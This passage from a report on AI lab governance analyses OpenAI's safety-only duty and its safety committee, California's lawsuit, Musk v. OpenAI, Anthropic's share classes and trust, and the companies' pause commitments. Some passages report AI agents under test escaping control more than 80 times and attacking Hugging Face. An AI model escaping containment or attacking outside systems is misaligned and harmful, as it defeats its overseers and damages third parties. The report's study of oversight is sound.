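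A director could argue, less convincingly, that the mission needs the money, because OpenAI pays for its research with investors' capital and a high share price is therefore a means of benefiting humanity. If a court accepted that, directors could consider the interests that the clause excludes. The Foundation's own stake creates the same temptation. A delay that lowered the company's value by 1.33%, as the imaginary one does, would cost the Foundation about $2.5 billion that it could have given to charity, more than double the $1 billion minimum that it planned in March 2026 to spend over the following year.

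Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* reads the mission more strictly. It quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that "the true mission isn't for OpenAI to build AGI" but for AGI to go well for humanity. On this reading, directors cannot treat staying ahead as a goal in itself. They would have to explain why everyone else is better off if OpenAI builds AGI first. The OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from the certificate of incorporation, supports this reading. In it, OpenAI commits to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI promised the states that the company would use these principles, but Not For Private Gain points out that this commitment is not in the certificate of incorporation, where it would bind the company.

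The clause therefore requires a delay only when the directors themselves conclude that humanity would be better off with one. It still restricts OpenAI's directors more than those of an ordinary PBC, who could reach the same conclusion and release the model anyway because stockholders' interests also count. If OpenAI's board accepted the estimate of $50 billion and thought the public would lose only $8 billion by waiting, it would have to wait.

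A breach would be hard to prove. Minutes that mentioned the cost to investors would be damaging, so any competent lawyer will tell the directors to leave it out. Not For Private Gain calls on the attorneys general to insist that the committee record its reasons for important safety decisions. This would help, although directors could still write down a reason that was not the real one.

### Can a charter switch off duties to stockholders?

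The memorandum describes the clause as consistent with section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law. That section puts the board in charge by default but lets a charter give the board's powers and duties to someone else, so it would clearly allow OpenAI's charter to give a decision to the Foundation. It is less clear that a charter can leave a decision with the directors but forbid them to consider stockholders' financial interests, because section 365 requires every PBC's directors to balance those interests against others.

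A critic could argue that section 365 is mandatory and overrides the clause. A defender could reply that section 141(a) allows exceptions in general terms, and that every investor in the new company took shares subject to the charter. Not For Private Gain seems to have taken the defender's view in May 2025, when it warned that the company's directors would owe no primary duty to the mission unless the charter changed their default obligations. No court appears to have ruled on such a clause.

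The uncertainty may not matter much, because few people would gain by raising it. An investor who sued over a delay would have to defeat both the clause and the protection that section 365 already gives PBC directors. The clause makes a difference mainly when someone challenges a release. OpenAI's directors would then have to argue that a rule their company had promised to two states had never been valid, and a judge would probably be unsympathetic.

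The committee's contract with the company gives it a separate source of power. Since 2024 Delaware's corporation law has expressly allowed a company to promise a stockholder that it will not take certain actions without another body's consent. If a court struck down the clause, the committee could still refuse to approve a release.

### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024 as an advisory body with Altman as one of its four leaders, according to OpenAI (2024). It now answers to the Foundation, and its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee can require safeguards or stop a release even when the risk thresholds in OpenAI's published safety framework would allow it.

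There is some evidence that the committee uses this power. Kolter testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested delays to models twice. He said its requests for information had ended up delaying releases many other times, and the company had not pushed back. These delays are the best evidence so far that a non-profit body can slow down a leading AI developer without the sort of crisis that followed Altman's dismissal in 2023. But Kolter did not give the length or cost of the delays, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether they lowered the company's value to investors. A board that accepts a week's wait for more data may still resist a three-month delay costing $20 billion.

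A power over releases is also of limited use against dangers that arise before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on models that OpenAI was still testing. The committee's remit includes "model development", so it could presumably have demanded stricter isolation or constant monitoring, but it would have needed to know that the existing precautions were failing. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack, but it has not said whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes.

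### Nine directors on both boards

By 28 October 2026, two of the Foundation's directors had to be off the company's board. Two directors met this requirement, Kolter and Paul Christiano, and neither had ever sat on that board. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who has worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Foundation added him to its own board on 9 September and announced that he would also join the safety committee and attend the company's board as a non-voting observer.

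This satisfied Delaware, which required at least two directors to serve only on the Foundation's board. California instead required "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair to serve only on the board of the non-profit, or NFP. If "current" meant someone who was a director when OpenAI signed in October 2025, Christiano does not qualify, and one of the existing directors should have stepped down from the company's board. If it meant anyone serving at the deadline, he qualifies. Even *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile assessment published a year after the deal, accepts that his appointment met the requirement, though "just barely".

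The other nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who campaigned against the restructuring, told Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, that this overlap significantly undermines the Foundation's power to hire and fire the company's directors. The Foundation's directors would mostly be deciding whether to dismiss themselves. Todor Markov, another former employee, thought the problem was a little less serious, because the attorneys general can enforce the duty that the Foundation's directors owe to its mission.

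Directors who sit on both boards ought to face no legal conflict on safety issues, since they must serve only the mission on each board. The conflict arises when they decide whether something is a safety issue. A director who has just been discussing how to raise money may find it hard to set aside what a delay would cost.

Some directors also have business interests. Not For Private Gain counted commercial ties to OpenAI or its market for six of the ten people who were Foundation directors before Christiano arrived. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. In July 2026 the Foundation and the company both appointed David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY (Dina 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Both banks are OpenAI customers. A customer isn't the same as an investor, and a bank has good reasons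 to want a safe model, but it also has reasons to want new models soon.

### The September 2026 review

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain reviewed twenty of OpenAI's commitments. It found that OpenAI had kept five, including the Foundation's control through the Class N shares and the committee's power to halt releases. It listed another eight as presumably kept, having found no sign of a breach. It rated one as partly kept, one as uncertain and two as not yet due. It rated the remaining three as potentially breached: the safety-only duty, the supply of staff and resources to the Foundation, and the independence of the company's directors.

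The criticism about resources has the best support. The committee consists of part-time directors, and the campaigners found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help these directors oversee the company. The Foundation also had no chief executive. A committee that relies on the company for its facts will struggle to challenge the company's account. At the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, Taylor described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to deny that the Foundation oversees safety.

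The evidence that OpenAI breached the safety-only duty is weaker. Not For Private Gain points to the attack on Hugging Face and the warnings that came before it. These show that OpenAI's precautions failed, but directors who consider only the mission can still supervise badly. Proving a breach would require evidence that the directors considered investors' financial interests when deciding a safety issue, and no such evidence is public.

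OpenAI does not seem to have published a reply to the review. Christiano's appointment dealt with one of the complaints in it, and OpenAI has defended its conduct against similar criticism from California.

### California goes to court

Bonta began investigating the Hugging Face attack and had subpoenaed OpenAI by the start of October, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. On 16 November 2026 he sued both the Foundation and the company. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, though it knew they were dangerous, and of misleading the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing,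 and that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted documents.

In a suit the court has yet to decide, Bonta is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office.

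California based its suit on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a legal claim against conduct that endangers the community. It could bring either claim against an AI developer that has no charity as its parent. Both are easier to prove than a breach of the safety-only clause, because the state does not have to show what the directors were thinking. So although an attorney general who negotiated the clause is now suing OpenAI over safety, the case may end without a ruling on the clause. Delaware does not appear to have taken any enforcement action.

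### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk, as a donor, tried to enforce OpenAI's original mission in court. He helped start OpenAI in 2015 and gave it $38 million before leaving its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, and later Microsoft. He claimed that the first three had breached a charitable trust by using a charity for private gain, that they had unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. OpenAI answered that his money was a gift without such conditions, and that he had known about its plans for a for-profit business and had not objected.

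On 18 May 2026 a jury of nine in Oakland, California, found unanimously that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Any harm to him had come before the cut-off dates, which fell between August 2021 and August 2022 depending on the claim, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The jury was advisory, so Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected its finding, but she adopted it. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a law firm's account in Chinese, explains that jurors had to skip the verdict form's remaining questions if the claims were out of time. They therefore never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

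Musk promised to appeal. He first had to deal with the fact that the judge had reserved other claims, mostly about competition, for a second phase, and a party normally cannot appeal until the whole case is over. On 19 May he asked her for a separate final judgment on the charity claims. By August she had not granted one and he had filed no notice of appeal, though Mondaq notes that she had appointed a mediator to try to settle the entire dispute. (xAI, his AI company, did appeal that summer, but in a separate case about trade secrets.)

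The verdict does little to settle whether a donor could enforce the 2025 promises, because Musk was suing over older events and the promises in the memorandum are to California, not to OpenAI's donors. His case does show that a long dispute over a charity's purpose can easily end without an answer, and that a donor who waits to see whether the mission survives may run out of time to sue.

### Other plaintiffs, and a stock market listing

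Members of the public are the mission's intended beneficiaries, but they cannot sue OpenAI's directors for neglecting it, which leaves the company's stockholders to do so. Section 367's 2% minimum shareholding applies to suits over how directors balance competing interests. The safety-only clause replaces that balancing, so a stockholder with a single share could arguably sue to enforce it. Most investors would not want to, but an employee who held some stock and had seen the test results might.

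OpenAI has not yet listed its shares, but Dina reported in July 2026 that it might do so in 2027. A listing would make suits over the ordinary balance practical, as it did at Anthropic. Issuing new shares would reduce the Foundation's voting power and make it easier for other stockholders to reach the two-thirds needed to remove a director. If the Foundation's voting power fell from 22% to 15%, they would need about 78% of the remaining votes instead of 86%.

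The Foundation would keep its power to appoint directors unless it agreed to give it up. New investors might ask it to do so, or ask for a narrower definition of safety. Obsolete had earlier reported that OpenAI told California in a letter that "many potential investors" had declined to invest because of its non-profit governance. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights and the committee's contract will survive a listing. If OpenAI proposed to weaken the Class N rights, the states would have 21 days to object in court. But the Foundation's board would decide whether to propose it as the company prepared to sell its shares, and nine of the board's eleven members also run that company.

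## Anthropic since its listing: the trust and the founders' vote

Anthropic reached the stock market before OpenAI. It relies on two special shares, rather than a charity above it, to protect its mission. One lets a trust choose most of the board, and the other gives the company's seven founders a majority of the votes on nearly everything else. This makes it very hard for investors to punish Anthropic for delaying a model, but it offers much less help to anyone who wants a delay that the founders oppose.

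Trading began on 19 November 2026. Because demand was strong, Anthropic sold about 980 million shares instead of the planned 825 million and charged $83 for each, above its earlier range of $70 to $78, The Tech Portal reported. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought a further $26 billion of shares privately. All six sell chips or computing power, so they have a reason beyond the share price to want AI developers to keep expanding.

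### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the October filing that contained its draft prospectus, describes five classes of stock. Only Class A trades on the Nasdaq.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | What it earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | General matters, with one vote a share but at most 49.9% of the total | A full share of the company's profits and value |
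| F | The seven founders, through Founder LLC (one share) | The same general matters, with 50.1% of the total | Nothing |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Electing and removing the trust's directors | Nothing |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | The same as Class A |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | Nothing |

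Anthropic's Class A shareholders together get at most 49.9% of the general vote, however many Class A shares the company issues. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the company's warning that these investors generally cannot change a result "regardless of how they vote".

According to Financial Express, each founder who stays on has one vote in Founder LLC, and a majority decides how to use the Class F share. Four founders can therefore outvote the other three and all outside investors combined. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes follow the split among Class A holders, so the investors would decide if one founder had left and the other six were tied.

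The founders' votes don't depend on how much of the company they own. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say over the controlling vote. The pledge ought to give them somewhat less financial reason to refuse a delay for safety. The hypothetical three-month delay lowers the company's value by 1.33%, which would cost a founder with $21 billion of stock about $280 million. After the pledge, the founder would personally lose $56 million of that, and the rest would come out of gifts to charity. A founder who expects those gifts to save lives may still care a great deal about the share price.

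Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic but can't vote their Class N shares. Anthropic has put another 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price, into a Public Benefit Fund. A Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share when its holder sells it to an unrelated buyer, but these conversions only divide the 49.9% of the vote among more holders.

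Class E is the most unusual of the five because, on thezvi's reading of the filing, employees get its votes almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. An engineer who keeps all her shares would have little say, and less than a colleague who has pledged most of his.

### Who chooses the seven directors

Just before the listing, the trust had the right to fill four of the board's seven seats. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a blogger's account of the company's September 2026 charter, common stockholders elected two more directors, the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei. Investors with preferred shares, which carry special rights, elected the seventh, Yasmin Razavi.

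Under the new structure, the trust elects three directors on its own and stockholders elect another three, in elections that the founders' 50.1% decides. The trust also nominates the seventh director, but according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. KSL reported that Daniela Amodei sits on this committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such committees, but it exempts companies in which one holder elects most of the board, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power.

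The trust elects four of seven directors, as The Tech Portal reported, but it can choose only three of them freely. Anthropic's description of the trust as "generally" having the authority to elect and remove its directors leaves room for this exception. Through the committee, the founders can turn down any candidate they dislike for the seventh seat, though they do not choose the director themselves.

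That veto matters because a majority is four. It also applies to the seat that has been hardest to keep filled. An earlier charter entitled the trust to elect three of the then five directors from November 2024, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* by ailabwatch. According to the business ethicist Ewan Kingston, the trust's appointees first made up a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, joined the board. In May another appointee, Jay Kreps, resigned, and by early October the trust had not replaced him. In nearly two years, the trustees had the majority they were entitled to for only a few weeks.

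Trustees who took a year and a half to fill their seats in quiet times seem unlikely to move quickly in an argument over a release, though some of the delay may have come from ordinary care in choosing people.

### A delay the founders want

Suppose the founders accept their safety staff's case for the three-month delay. Their three directors vote for it, and the seventh, whom they had to approve, probably does too. The board can then hold the model back even if all three of the trust's directors object. The investors who lose money can't vote anyone out. A stockholder with $2 million of shares can sue over how the board balanced the interests at stake, but public benefit corporation law protects directors who were informed and had no conflict of interest.

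The founders' vote also blocks the takeovers that Hart and Zingales blamed for amoral drift. A bidder who promised higher profits could buy every Class A share on the market and still have only 49.9% of the vote. Anthropic told investors that its structure could make it harder to complete an unwanted merger or remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

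Investors and staff could still sell their shares. Most people who held stock before the listing agreed not to sell for up to 180 days, or until mid-May 2027 at the latest. The founders and anyone with more than 0.5% agreed to wait up to a year. Exceptions cover about 3.6 billion shares, and employees other than the founders could sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day. OpenAI's staff were also waiting to sell shares when its board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. If Anthropic announced a delay in April 2027, it would affect employees just before most of them could sell, though few would resign over a fall of about 1% in the share price.

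This protection is valuable because the chief executive of an ordinary listed company who gave up $20 billion for public safety would have to worry about the next board election, and Dario Amodei doesn't. But it would also protect him if he wasted the $20 billion, or released a model that his own safety staff had begged him to hold back.

### A delay the founders oppose

Suppose the safety staff ask for their three months, the founders refuse, and the trustees side with the staff. The trustees have no authority over releases, so they can't order a delay, and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they have no direct power to dismiss Amodei. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop a release itself, but Anthropic's trustees have to work through directors, who owe the company the same duties as any other director and don't take instructions from the people who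 elected them.

The trustees would at least have a good chance of finding out about the dispute. Under an agreement with the company, they can ask for any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse a request in order to protect customers' confidential data, or when the effort would be clearly out of proportion to the benefit. Neither exception should cover the results of a safety test. The September charter also required Anthropic to warn the trust before certain actions, and loops gives two examples: transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring most of the company's shares. Neither example covers releasing a model to customers, so the trustees may have to know what to ask.

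The board then votes on the delay. If the trust's three directors support it and the founders' three oppose it, the seventh director decides. If the seventh seat is empty, the vote is tied. Under the September charter, the chief executive broke ties if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. If that rule survived the listing, the founders don't need a friendly seventh director. The committee could keep the seat empty by refusing every candidate, and Amodei, as chief executive, would break ties.

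The trustees can replace their own three directors at any time. That would help if one of those directors had voted for release, but it wouldn't get the trustees a fourth vote. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told La Nación that trustees who disagree with the directors would have to go to the trouble of removing them and "may not be able to remove a majority".

The trustees could do better, but only if a fourth cautious director joined the board. The committee must consent to removing the seventh director as well as to appointing one. If the founders approved someone who turned out to be more cautious than they had hoped, they might be unable to replace that person until the trustees agreed. Boards also normally choose who sits on their committees, so four cautious directors might be able to take control of the nominating committee from the founders, unless the charter prevents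 it.

Four directors could vote for the delay and dismiss Amodei if he ignored them, as OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. But the founders run the company and know its staff, and they could respond by leaving together. They might also be able to get rid of the trust.

The board does have a safety and risk committee. KSL reported in October that its members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Both hold seats that the trust fills. A committee like this gives the board a regular way to hear bad news from the safety staff, which Blue Bell's directors allegedly lacked. But two members can't outvote the other directors, and KSL's account of the filing doesn't mention any power to halt a release.

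### The trustees

The trust has five seats, four of which were filled in late October. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs it. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis, joined in the summer of 2026. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, joined in October.

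Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The present four cover the last three fields better than the first. None is known mainly for work on AI safety, and thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reports that the trust also advises the company's leaders on major decisions about AI's risks. Trustees don't need to be able to run a dangerous-capability test themselves, but when Anthropic's researchers disagree about whether a test result is alarming, four people from other fields will depend heavily on whoever explains it to them.

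Trustees serve one year at a time and choose their own successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. Neither investors nor founders can vote a trustee out. The short terms produce turnover. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had become a trustee. He was still serving when Bernanke arrived, according to Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*, but was gone by the time Lichtenberg listed the trustees in October.

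A one-year term lets trustees drop a colleague who neglects the job. It also lets them drop, within months and without giving a reason, one who has angered them, perhaps by pressing for a confrontation.

### Who can end the trust

Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who designed the trust, wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. They called this a "failsafe" for stockholders and said the required majority would grow over time, as the technology became more powerful. Fried and Reiter recommend this kind of kill switch. Reports before the listing put the threshold at 85% of stockholders' votes.

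The rules were spread over several documents, some of them private. The earlier charter that ailabwatch obtained from Delaware required approval from at least 75% of the board, meaning four of the five directors, as well as the stockholders' supermajority, to change its provisions on the trust. The September 2026 charter let stockholders convert the trust's share into an ordinary one only if the trust agreed. loops found nothing in that charter that would let stockholders override the trustees, and presumed that this power was in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

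Anthropic has since rewritten its share classes, so the 85% figure may no longer apply. After reading the October filing, thezvi concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. That would explain why Anthropic created Class E, whose holders vote only on special matters. It would also mean that the failsafe, which Morley and colleagues designed to protect stockholders from the trustees, now protects the founders instead, and that only the employees can stop the founders from using it.

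Suppose instead that the old 85% threshold survived and the Class F share counts towards it. The founders would have 50.1% of the vote and would need another 34.9%, or about 70% of all the Class A votes. Investors would then have a real say in the decision, but they could never end the trust alone, because without the founders they would have at most 49.9%. Before the listing, any group of investors could in principle have been part of an 85% majority.

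It is hard to guess how much the employees would protect the trust. They would vote in proportion to what they have promised to charity, and people who give away their wealth may take a mission more seriously than most. Yet most of OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive against a board trying to defend a mission. Anthropic's staff would be choosing between founders they work with every day and trustees many of them have presumably never met. Their pledged stock is also worth more to their chosen charities if the model goes on sale.

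The possibility of such a vote could affect who becomes a director even if nobody ever holds one, because trustees who expect to lose it will pick directors the founders accept.

### $1.3 billion a week

Investors have little power to vote against a delay, but Anthropic also has bills to pay. It has promised to spend $895.4 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and related infrastructure. Of that, $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, or about $1.3 billion a week. The amount due in those twelve months is slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

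Anthropic can still afford a short delay. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to cover those payments for almost two years without any revenue or any money from the listing. During the hypothetical three-month delay, it would owe about $17.5 billion. It would still earn revenue from its older models, so even a badly timed delay would not put those payments in doubt. If Anthropic's directors claimed that they could not afford three months of testing, the claim would be hard to believe.

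A pause of a year or more would be harder to afford. About $826 billion of Anthropic's commitments would remain after the first twelve months. Paying that off evenly over the following nine years would take roughly $92 billion a year, about a third more than the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace, and it would also have salaries and other costs to pay. The commitments make sense only if revenue keeps growing fast. Most of that revenue comes from models less than six months old, so Anthropic would soon have trouble if it stopped releasing new ones.

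Anthropic also cannot cancel many of the contracts. The Los Angeles Times listed $120.5 billion owed to a SpaceX subsidiary, $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, under several deals that require payment whether or not Anthropic uses the computing. Many of Anthropic's customers, however, can cut their spending at any time. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, according to thezvi, so lenders see some risk that it will not meet its obligations.

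Google, Amazon and Microsoft are also stockholders, and SpaceX develops a rival model. None of these suppliers needs a vote to put pressure on Anthropic, because each can sue on its contract for a definite sum if Anthropic misses a payment. Anyone who wants to hold Anthropic to its public purpose has a far weaker legal position. By signing these contracts, the present board has also limited what a more cautious board could afford to do in 2030.

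Anthropic could have protected itself by negotiating a right to suspend purchases during a safety pause. Suppliers would have charged for this right, because they rely on purchase commitments when they borrow to build data centres. The price Anthropic agreed to would have shown how likely it thought a pause was.

### When the founders leave

The founders' majority isn't permanent. Lichtenberg reports that the Class F share disappears once the number of founders in Founder LLC has been below three for 90 days. The Los Angeles Times gives a later date, about three years after fewer than three remain with the company. The two accounts may describe different events, because a founder could leave Anthropic's staff before leaving Founder LLC. In both accounts, five of the seven founders have to leave before either period begins.

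Class A stockholders would then elect the directors whom the trust does not choose. The board would be divided into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats would be up for election each year. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove directors on such a board only for cause. KSL links this arrangement to an older defence against hostile takeovers, and to Anthropic's fear that its technology could fall into the wrong hands.

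If the Class F votes lapsed, the employees' Class E votes would lapse with them. On thezvi's reading, this would remove the two groups that can now jointly overrule the trust. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trustees would become the most powerful group in the company. Anthropic has also planned for the trust losing its share. Even if the share passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions.

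thezvi expects the founders' control to end well after Anthropic thinks humans will lose control of the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic is right about the timing, the trustees will gain full power only after the decisions where they would have been most useful.

### A modest experiment, and its critics

Morley and colleagues advised Anthropic on the trust, so their article is an advocate's account, but it explains the design clearly. The founders believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful and that laws did not yet constrain its developers as they constrain other dangerous industries. They also believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it led in technology and sales. The design therefore had to keep investors willing to fund the company while giving real influence to someone without a financial stake. The lawyers called it a "modest experiment" and intended it to change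 with experience.

Some features that look like weaknesses follow from this aim. Trustees who must go through directors are less likely to dismiss a chief executive over a weekend. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* reports that in November 2023 investors and customers asked Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, whether what had happened at OpenAI could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it couldn't. If he was right that the trustees can't act as abruptly as OpenAI's board did, their power to act in an emergency is also limited.

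The case for the founders' vote is newer. In the filing, Anthropic called the seven founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. They left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed together since. The arrangement also spreads control over seven people, whereas SpaceX concentrates it in Elon Musk. For the founders to make a bad decision, four of them would have to be wrong, or tempted, at the same time, which is a fair reason not to treat the two companies as equivalent. But seven people who have worked side by side for years, own similar stakes and chose one another are less likely to catch a shared mistake than seven strangers.

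Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told La Nación she thinks that people in Silicon Valley's "echo chambers" sincerely believe their work is good for humanity, but may not ask the right questions about how to measure that. She expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly. The Los Angeles Times columnist Michael Hiltzik thinks investors can do nothing if management fails. He also asks what would happen if the trustees decided that the founders had lost their devotion to safety and the trust's directors tried to change course. Under the voting rules, the founders would probably win.

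loops wants Anthropic to publish the trust agreement and the agreement on how the parties vote for directors. This would cost the company very little. Outsiders could then see exactly who can end the trust, and a trustee under pressure could point to a public rule.

### From investors to founders

Investors have lost formal power since the September charter. They used to have their own director, Razavi, whose approval mattered for some issues of new stock. Under earlier versions of the charter, certain decisions needed approval from either that director or 61% of the board. Now the founders' votes decide who holds the three seats that stockholders fill. The founders were already strong before the listing, though, because investors had never controlled the board and the Amodeis held two of its seats.

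The trust has also given up some of its power over appointments, though this has attracted less notice. It could previously fill four seats alone, but filling one of them now requires the consent of a committee that the founders are likely to control. The seven founders gained power at the expense of both the trust and Wall Street, so an account in which the trust and the founders jointly took power from Wall Street is incomplete.

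None of these people has a duty to choose safety when it costs money. The directors must balance investors' interests against the public's, and they may favor either. The trustees' duty is similar, because the trust's purpose is to see that Anthropic combines profit with its mission and with the interests of the people it affects. The company can sue to enforce that purpose, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough, but the public can't. The most likely plaintiffs are therefore a board that is unhappy with the trustees and investors who think the trustees are too cautious.

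The founders are even less constrained. Dario and Daniela Amodei owe duties as directors, and any founder who is an officer also owes duties. But when the seven founders vote their Class F share, they act as stockholders, who may generally vote as they please. If four of them decided to replace every cautious director whose seat they control, a member of the public would have no claim against them.

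## Company promises to pause, and the pauses of 2026

Anthropic's founders may have no duty to the public when they vote, but in 2023 the company publicly promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. Over the next ten months, Anthropic and OpenAI still stopped or postponed work on their most capable models several times, sometimes when no published policy required it.

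### From a test result to a stop

A safety framework sets out which safeguards a developer will apply at each level of model capability. The company chooses the dangers that worry it most, such as help with biological weapons, and describes how capable a model must be for each danger to become serious. It then tests whether its models have reached those levels. If a model reaches a level before the matching safeguards are ready, the company is supposed to hold it back until they are.

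OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels. OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before it releases a model rated "High". For a model rated "Critical", it also needs adequate safeguards during development, and it must halt development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate. An internal advisory group recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and the Safety and Security Committee can overrule them.

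Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, because of its skill at hacking. OpenAI decided on 7 August 2026 that Astra might have reached that level and confirmed it on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. In between, it paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). OpenAI judges both whether a model has reached a level and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can therefore wait to confirm a rating until the safeguards are ready, and so avoid a full halt.

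OpenAI introduced a much stricter rule for its daily work that August. If its monitoring system finds that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In most release decisions, by contrast, somebody has to make the case for stopping.

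Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, staff prepare a safety case when a model reaches a "critical capability level". A safety case is a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company's own governance bodies decide whether to accept it before the model is released.

All three companies have left themselves room to respond to careless rivals. OpenAI may adjust its requirements, as long as the overall risk does not rise, if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Google DeepMind warned in February 2025 that it might adopt its measures only if other developers adopted similar ones. Anthropic has gone furthest by making nearly all its promises to delay depend on what its competitors do.

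### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

Anthropic wrote in its original 2023 policy that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when its safety procedures could not keep up (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. But a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, as long as Anthropic publicly admitted the risk and pressed the American government to act.

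The February rewrite separated the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Most of the demanding safeguards for the most dangerous models are now in the second group, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to adopting that group unilaterally. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, but describes them as targets on which it will grade itself rather than hard commitments.

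Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July, contains two promises to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, meaning ones that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that have helped double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
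- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The racing model predicts the most danger in this case, which is probably also the one Anthropic is most likely to face. Both promises also require "clear" or "strong" evidence about rivals, so Anthropic has not committed to delay if it is unsure what they are doing.

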